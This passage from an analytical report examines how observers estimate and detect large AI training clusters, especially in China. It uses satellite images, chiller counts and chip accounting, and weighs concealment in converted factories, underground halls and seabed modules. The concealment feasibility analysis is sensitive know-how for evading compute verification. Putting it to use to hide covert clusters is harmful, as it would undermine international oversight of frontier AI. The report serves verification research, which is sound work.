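But the sites companies link for frontier training are mostly large. Google has three sites about 24 km apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs and another about 80 km away, according to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*. Epoch AI expects commercial clusters above 10 GW to consist of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. An analyst could see every site of that size. Dividing a gigawatt among 200 sites makes much less commercial sense, because the company would have to staff, maintain and repair every extra site and link.

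### China's Future Network Test Facility

In December 2025 several news outlets reported that China had linked data centers in 40 cities into something like a single computer. Aliyeva's *China unveils largest AI supercomputer* (2025) puts the system's efficiency at about 98%. Gizmodo's *China launches 34175 mile AI network that acts like one massive supercomputer* (2025) traces the news to the state-run Science and Technology Daily. If the reports were right, a Chinese developer could spread its computing across many sites with almost no loss of efficiency.

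Official descriptions are more modest. A Shenzhen government page, 河套网's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021), calls it a basic science project and dates it to 2013, when China's State Council listed it among 16 major science projects. That was long before anyone trained large language models. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) describes a testbed for new kinds of network. According to RCC, it can run 4,096 tests at once, which suggests that many researchers share it.

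The best-known result is a file transfer. China Daily reports that it took 1.6 hours instead of the 699 days it would have taken on the traditional internet. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* gives the amount of data as 72 terabytes, so the speed was

72 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / 5,760 seconds = 100 gigabits per second

That is the capacity of one of the network's optical channels. The 699 days imply a speed of under 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, so the comparison is little use for judging the links data centers normally use.

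One such channel would take 160 seconds to send a two-byte update for each of a trillion parameters. Conventional training, which exchanges updates every few seconds, would stall. The network has more than one channel, but one would be enough if a developer spread the exchange over 24 steps of 10 seconds each (240 seconds in total), as the newer algorithms allow.

The facility could therefore help with training at several sites. But a file transfer can't show that training would be 98% efficient, because that depends on how long the chips wait for each other during a real run. Developing Telecoms describes a more relevant test, in which the state carrier China Telecom trained a large model across several data centers. A network adds no chips, and the data centers it connects use as much power and give off as much heat as before.

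### Converted factories

A data center inside an existing factory needs no cleared land or new roof, the signs easiest to see in cheap images. Teague and colleagues think it is much easier to hide a data center in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed, because deliveries and staff attract little attention and there is hardly any construction to see. Converting a building can also be quick, as Colossus 1 showed.

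The cooling equipment is harder to disguise. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with 150 MW of IT power has to get rid of about 165 MW of heat, which takes more than 80 large chillers or about 22 large cooling-tower cells. New rows of chillers would stand out beside a furniture factory. They would be less conspicuous at a chemical plant or steelworks that already had cooling towers. An analyst would also have to check whether such a plant was still making anything.

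Epoch AI cites two aluminium smelters in the Persian Gulf region that draw 1.2 and 1.6 GW, as much as the largest AI clusters. At 13.5 MWh per tonne, a smelter using 150 MW should produce about 97,000 tonnes a year. That fills about nine 30-tonne trucks a day, and the smelter needs about twice that weight of alumina delivered. If the power lines are still in use but the trucks and stockpiles have gone, something else is using the electricity. This check is weaker if the owner converts only part of the plant to computing, because the traffic then falls instead of stopping.

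An owner who generates power on site can stay out of the utility's records, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. But an analyst can look for a gas plant's exhaust and its fuel supply.

### Underground halls

Putting the computers underground hides the building and, if the chillers are underground too, most of the equipment an analyst would count, but it doesn't hide the digging. A 10 MW AI facility fits into about 2,000 square metres, so 150 MW needs about 30,000. If the hall is 6 metres high, the builder has to remove 180,000 cubic metres of rock, which takes up perhaps 270,000 cubic metres once broken. Spread over ten hectares, the heap would be nearly 3 metres deep. Teague and colleagues point out that a builder could use an old mine or pass the work off as mining or civil engineering, so a heap of rock is weak evidence of a data center.

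A hidden cluster still has to get rid of its heat. Removing 165 MW with air that warms by 10°C takes almost 14,000 cubic metres of air a second. At 10 metres per second, that air needs openings totalling about 1,400 square metres, far more than an underground car park needs. Water can carry the same heat through much smaller pipes, but the water then warms a river or lake or goes to cooling towers on the surface.

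*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists geophysical sensing, which intelligence agencies already use, among the ways to detect underground construction. Sensors can also pick up vibration from fans and compressors in a finished data hall, but only from close by, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Damping could also weaken the vibration.

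### Underwater modules

In September 2026 Teague and colleagues published a study of whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would not be serious obstacles. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, and submarine cables already carry gigawatts. Seawater cools so well that in Microsoft's Natick trials, cooling used only 3% of the power drawn by a capsule 11 metres underwater.

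The main obstacle to putting a large cluster underwater is maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many faults only need a restart, but others need someone to replug a connector or clean an optical fibre, and in existing underwater designs nobody can reach the hardware until a ship lifts the whole module.

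The low failure rate in the second Natick trial doesn't solve this problem. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and no people. But that capsule drew 240 kW and had no AI chips, and nitrogen does little for faulty optical links. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but this would make the project slower and more expensive.

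Commercial projects are also far smaller than a frontier AI cluster. The Chinese company Highlander was running 2.3 MW at its partly submerged site near Shanghai in May 2026. Teague and colleagues assume 75 to 100 modules of 2 MW each, or 150 to 200 MW in total, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

Once in place, the modules would be hard to detect. Optical and radar satellites can't see equipment 35 metres down. In calm water the heat might warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, but ordinary coastal currents would usually dilute it to less than the natural variation in temperature. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, which an underwater microphone could pick up from perhaps 5 to 20 km away. The microphone would generally have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

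Construction is easier to detect. Of the world's approximately 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables such a cluster would need, and analysts can track them by radar and by their radio transponders. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, so few shipyards can make the pressure hulls, and those yards are visible from orbit. The shortage of yards is a weaker barrier for China than for most states because China already has them, and an analyst would have to distinguish the modules from its other naval and offshore work.

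Frequent repair trips would expose the site again after it opened. Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than a disguised factory or an underground hall. This comparison is probably the study's weakest point, because the study analyses the underwater case in detail and the two alternatives in only a few sentences.

### What observers can rule out when an owner is hiding

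Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) estimate that without deliberate concealment, most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable. With concealment, they think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000, although hiding the larger size would be difficult. The first estimate relies on one classifier test, and the second is a judgment about active concealment, which they list among the subjects they haven't investigated enough. Being unable to rule out hidden sites is also not an estimate of how likely they are.

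A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be small compared with Colossus 2, but it would still leave a serious gap in a treaty because it could match GPT-4's training run in under four days.

To limit how large a hidden cluster could be, Koopmanschap and Barten count chips:

chips of unknown ownership = chips produced − chips traced to a company

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and 15.7 million traced to a company, which leaves 4.5 million untraced. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million. If so, the largest hidden cluster could have no more than about a million chips.

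That limit is very loose. A million Ascend 910Cs have about half the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and a million Nvidia Blackwell chips have more than Colossus 2. The final step from 4.5 million to one million is also a guess.

A bigger problem is that knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The sites Epoch AI had identified held about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. The other 17 million were elsewhere, though most had a known owner. If a government ordered a well-known company to run a secret cluster, it couldn't be detected from the chip count. Epoch AI's coverage has grown since then, but most of the world's AI computing capacity still hasn't been located.

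The method is especially weak for China. Of the 4.5 million untraced chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The count may also miss chips that a Chinese manufacturer secretly delivers to the state, since these might not appear in sales figures. Power limits how many chips could be hidden at a single site more than the chip count does. If all 1.12 million were 910Cs, they would need about 1.8 GW of IT power, and a site that size would be very hard to hide.

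Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that inspections focused on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite being inspected. States later strengthened the system, and it has had no known major failures since, partly because national intelligence agencies tip off the inspectors. However, some failures could have gone undetected.

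AI inspectors would need similar tips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects and suggests financial rewards and asylum for their families. Scher's model is an American program for reporting financial crime that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Human sources matter even more for detecting research than for detecting training, because research can use much smaller clusters. About half of the new techniques behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small.

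### Why Chinese chips are harder to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kW per H100-equivalent in their threshold, but Huawei's chips need about twice as much power for the same computing. The table uses the earlier estimates of computing per megawatt.

| Chips | H100e in a 10 MW site | IT power for 100,000 H100e (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 11,800 | 85 |
| Nvidia H100 | 7,100 | 141 |
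| Ascend 910C and 910B | 4,800 | 208 |
| Ascend 950 series | 2,800 | 360 |

A state that used Ascend 910s would therefore have to hide about two and a half times as much power and cooling as one that used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. To keep every site at or below 10 MW, it would need 21 sites instead of nine. If an observer can reliably find any site above a certain power, the largest Ascend cluster that could escape detection would have less than half the computing capacity of the largest Blackwell cluster that could. Huawei's newest chips increase this disadvantage, at least under Epoch AI's assumptions about their power use.

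The advantage disappears if the state saves its best chips for the hidden site. About 40,000 smuggled Blackwell chips would provide 100,000 H100-equivalents while drawing only 85 MW. An analyst who found an 85 MW hall and assumed it held Ascend chips would estimate about 41,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the true figure.

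## The satellite companies and analysts who produce the estimates

Nearly all public estimates of AI clusters start with images from a few companies that own satellites. Resellers distribute the images, and a handful of research groups count the chillers in them. Each organization has its own source of income, which affects what it studies and how much of its evidence others can see.

### Who takes and sells the pictures

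| Company | What it offers | Main use for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Vantor | 10 satellites, about 30 cm resolution, up to 15 visits a day to priority spots | Counting fans |
| Airbus | About 30 cm resolution | Counting fans |
| BlackSky | About 35 cm resolution, frequent visits | Following construction closely |
| Planet | About 200 satellites, near-daily coverage at about 3 m | Noticing new sites |
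| SatVu | Thermal images at 3.5 m | Seeing which equipment is warm |

The fleet sizes and Vantor's revisit rate come from Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. All five companies sell images or subscriptions, and governments are among their biggest customers. They release a few pictures of newsworthy events for free and reserve the rest for paying customers. SatVu, a young company, has also relied on venture capital.

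Resellers such as SkyWatch and SkyFi make money on each order and let small customers buy single images without a large contract. Epoch AI mostly uses SkyWatch, both to buy existing images and to have Vantor or Airbus take new ones.

SkyFi also delivers pictures from Vexcel, which photographs the ground from aircraft. Epoch AI's close-ups of the chillers at Abilene and the cooling towers at Omaha both came from Vexcel. Foreign analysts can't take aerial photographs over Inner Mongolia, so they count fans at Chinese sites in satellite images, which are usually less sharp. This is another reason to expect larger errors in estimates for Chinese sites than in the American tests.

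### Open spreadsheets and a paid model

Epoch AI is a nonprofit whose database anyone can download for free and reuse with credit. When the project began, it also released the satellite images it had commissioned (Epoch AI, 2025). Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of its researchers, told 404 Media that insiders already have plenty of proprietary data and most other people have none.

Outsiders can check much of Epoch AI's entry for Huawei's Horinger campus. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images, dates each observation, explains why it thinks each building is running and links to the calculations. Readers who doubt the 76% occupancy rate can redo the calculations with another number. Fake images are a growing worry because AI can now alter pictures convincingly, but a reader who suspects one can order an image from another seller.

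Openness also lets readers reconstruct a revision. An older version of Epoch AI's Zhangbei entry listed 66,000 H100e for the 85 MW then running, or about 780 per megawatt. At that ratio, the 169 MW in the current entry would support 131,000 H100e, almost exactly the total before the fourfold cut in July. This confirms that the cut came from a change in the assumed chips, not in the power estimate.

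Free data has the drawback that old copies stay in circulation. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first, but Colossus 2 had overtaken it by the end of the month.

SemiAnalysis makes its money from newsletter subscriptions and data products. In September 2026 it launched a model of Chinese data centers, which it sells through its sales team. Everlyn and colleagues write that the model covers more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators, and includes a construction status and quarterly delivery forecast through 2032 for each facility, the tenant of each building, and a record of leases signed and delivered.

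The tenant data could show who uses a site, which images can't. At the VNET campus in Ulanqab, Epoch AI says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. If SemiAnalysis has evidence of a lease there, its customers know more, but outsiders can't judge that evidence. SemiAnalysis also visits sites, including the Galaxy campus, where the lack of a central chiller plant would have been hard to establish from satellite images.

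The model still lacks important information for finding frontier AI clusters. Everlyn and colleagues list AI capacity among the layers they plan to add, so at launch customers could learn who rents a hall but not how many AI chips it holds.

Readers can check very little without paying. One exception is the claim that GDS and VNET signed 1.3 GW of orders in the first half of 2026, since both companies report to American investors. The national total of 24 GW is harder to test because only customers can see the building-level data behind it. A customer could test the model by buying images of 20 randomly chosen buildings.

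The two groups also count different things. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis ranks clusters that span several campuses, and its top two were Google's sites around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. SemiAnalysis put the Columbus cluster above 1 GW, with only about 500 MW of that for AI. Epoch AI seldom groups buildings more than 10 km apart and counts only AI capacity. Lists of the largest data centers can therefore differ even if the two groups agree about every building.

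The Federation of American Scientists is a nonprofit that relies on grants and donations. It has published methods and case studies, including one on Ajman, but no regularly updated database. The Ajman study is the easiest to repeat because its images were free.

### What 46% coverage means

Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the computing capacity of its listed sites with its estimate of the total capacity of all AI chips sold. On 3 December 2026 the result was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That interval implies that the missing sites have from about a quarter to more than twice as much computing capacity as the listed ones.

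| Date | Sites listed | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Late November to early December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The figures come from Epoch AI's launch announcement, its September update and its current database. The first 73 additions raised coverage by 29 points and the next 13 by two. The interval is too wide to make much of a two-point change, but diminishing returns are likely because analysts naturally list the biggest sites first and companies keep installing chips elsewhere. Epoch AI also sets a threshold of roughly 100 MW at full size, lower outside the United States, and mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024. An older Chinese data hall refitted for AI could easily be left out.

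Coverage of 46% doesn't mean a 46% chance of finding a secret site. Suppose that half of the world's AI capacity belongs to owners who publicise their sites, and that Epoch AI finds 90% of that half but only 2% of the rest:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 46%

A government that kept quiet about its cluster would then face a 2% chance of discovery. (The numbers are invented, but Epoch AI does find most sites through announcements, news and other people's lists.)

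### The missing Chinese sites

At least five of the 99 sites are in China: VNET's in Ulanqab, Huawei's in Horinger and Wuhu, Alibaba's in Zhangbei and Envision's Galaxy. Together they account for 875 MW, under 6% of the 15.7 GW in the database.

The five sites hold 337,000 H100e, or about 15% of China's AI capacity if Epoch AI's estimates are right. Epoch AI put the world total at roughly 15 million H100e in late 2025 and estimated that year that China had 15% of it, which would be about 2.25 million. The five sites' share is a third of the worldwide coverage rate, and the real share could be lower because Chinese companies have kept buying chips. As a rough cross-check, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100e, which is twice what the five sites hold in chips of every kind.

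The missing 1.9 million H100e would fill about 24 more campuses like Horinger. That is hard to reconcile with the search Cottier and Bye describe. They looked broadly across the major Chinese hubs, reviewed several of the top contenders in depth, and concluded that only the Ulanqab and Wuhu sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Most of the missing chips may be in dozens of smaller sites, and some may be in warehouses or in rented halls abroad. The 15% share may also be too high. A few large undiscovered campuses would also explain the gap, and the public data can't rule them out.

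Much of the gap has practical causes. Epoch AI began with American sites, where permits are online and companies seek publicity. Chinese sites require Chinese-language research and more purchased images, and the resulting estimates are less certain. Epoch AI also anonymizes the data on clusters in China and Hong Kong in the public version of *GPU Clusters*, its older database of more than 500 clusters, while publishing full data on the others. That may protect sources, but it prevents outsiders from checking the entries that are hardest to verify.

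### Who pays, and how that could bias the results

When a company announces a gigawatt campus, the news stories lead analysts to buy images, which produce more stories. There were six sources on Abilene's power, but there might be none for an unannounced site of the same size. Limited budgets make this imbalance worse. In March 2026 Epoch AI received $2.74 million for its public data center tracker, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. If it spent the whole grant on images at $15 per square kilometre, it could photograph less than 2% of China once, so it has to look where it already has a lead.

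That grant came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also pays for a lot of work on the risks of advanced AI. It has given about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts. Epoch AI has also done paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, whose computing capacity it estimates, and it holds some semiconductor and AI stocks.

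None of this shows that the estimates are slanted. Most of the listed work for AI companies concerned tests of their models. Epoch AI says it doesn't lobby, and it looks for editorial independence when choosing partners. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, which is a better safeguard. But a funder with that large a share could change what gets tracked by ending a grant.

Other producers have a more obvious stake in what they report. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), includes a map of Chinese AI data centers, and its subtitle links them to "military ambitions". Strider sells strategic intelligence, and SCSP exists to strengthen America's position in AI and other technologies. Both organizations benefit if the Chinese total is large and threatening, though the map could still be accurate.

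The pressure can push totals down as well as up. A chipmaker that opposes export controls benefits if China looks strong without its chips, while an official who defends the controls benefits if China looks weak. Investors want accurate numbers because they lose money on wrong ones, but a firm selling to them has a reason to say that everyone else has misjudged the market. Everlyn and colleagues made that argument when they introduced their product, and they may well be right. A reader should still give more weight to the parts of any estimate that someone with the opposite interest could check.

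### Government customers and secret systems

In the United States, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) runs the spy satellites and buys commercial images for the government. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets images and buys analysis. In 2022 the NRO signed ten-year contracts with Planet, BlackSky and Maxar, whose imaging business is now Vantor. Maxar's contract was worth up to $3.24 billion and BlackSky's up to $1.02 billion. If the NRO spent the full amount, BlackSky would receive as much each year as its total revenue in 2024. A company that relies so heavily on one government customer will probably build the satellites that customer wants, and research groups buy the remaining imaging time.

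Under its Luno contracts, set up in 2024 and 2025 with a combined ceiling of $490 million, NGA pays companies to analyse commercial images for signs of economic, environmental and military activity. Data centers would fit that description, although the public summaries don't mention them specifically. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House directed agencies to prioritise intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that matter for national security, but it didn't specify the methods. It is not publicly known whether the government has a good estimate of China's computing capacity.

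Secret satellites take sharper pictures than commercial ones. In 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and outside experts put its resolution at about 10 cm. At that resolution, a chiller fan 0.9 m across spans nine pixels instead of three, so analysts would be less likely to mistake a condenser for a cooling tower.

Sharper images wouldn't be enough to determine the number of chips. Even a perfect measurement of Horinger's cooling capacity would only cut the uncertainty about its computing capacity from a factor of about two to about 1.7. To reduce it further, an agency would need to know which chips Huawei delivered and how many racks are full. It is more likely to learn this from intercepted messages or an informant than from satellite images.

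Governments can also find public estimates useful even when they have better ones of their own. Korda (2026) reports in *Eyes in the Sky* that diplomats use outside estimates of nuclear arsenals to talk with other countries without revealing secrets. An American negotiator could cite Epoch AI's figure for Horinger in the same way.

### When sellers hold images back

Private satellite companies have no general duty to sell images promptly or to everyone. Scientific American reports that in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Planet sent journalists pictures of the damage and later announced a 14-day delay on images of parts of the Middle East. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to a service that supplied commercial images Washington had bought, then restored it within days. US law also lets the government order licensed companies to limit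 what they collect or release.

A two-week delay can make an image useless in a war, but it hardly matters for tracking data centers. The record for computing capacity at one site grows by about 5% in two weeks if it doubles every seven months, and Epoch AI's images of Chinese sites are often months apart anyway. A long block on images of one region would be serious. An analyst could turn to Airbus, which is European, but could no longer compare images from different sellers and might wait longer for each one. Free Sentinel-2 images would still show new roofs, but not the fans on them.

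### The missile silos of 2021

The best-known discovery that open-source analysts have made in China was of nuclear missile silos. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists matched a short state-television video of a military exercise to satellite images. This led him to a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where China was building new types of silo under inflatable domes. Within a month, Korda and other researchers had found three more fields, with room for 320 silos, by searching for the same domes. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the discoveries.

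The domes were supposed to protect the silos from the desert weather and hide them from satellites, but they gave analysts a shape to search for. Hundreds of identical domes in a desert have few innocent explanations. Chillers are weaker evidence because they have many ordinary uses, and someone who found 320 rows of them in northern China would have found ordinary cloud data centers.

Counting silos also didn't show how many held missiles, and people who study data centers face a similar problem. In late 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 silos, perhaps a third of the total.

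Kristensen's most precise estimate was of the US stockpile, which he and Robert Norris put at 5,100 warheads in 2010, just before the government disclosed that it had 5,113. They had decades of budget papers, treaty data and released documents to work from. Analysts of Chinese AI clusters have a few years of images and almost no official figures to compare them with.
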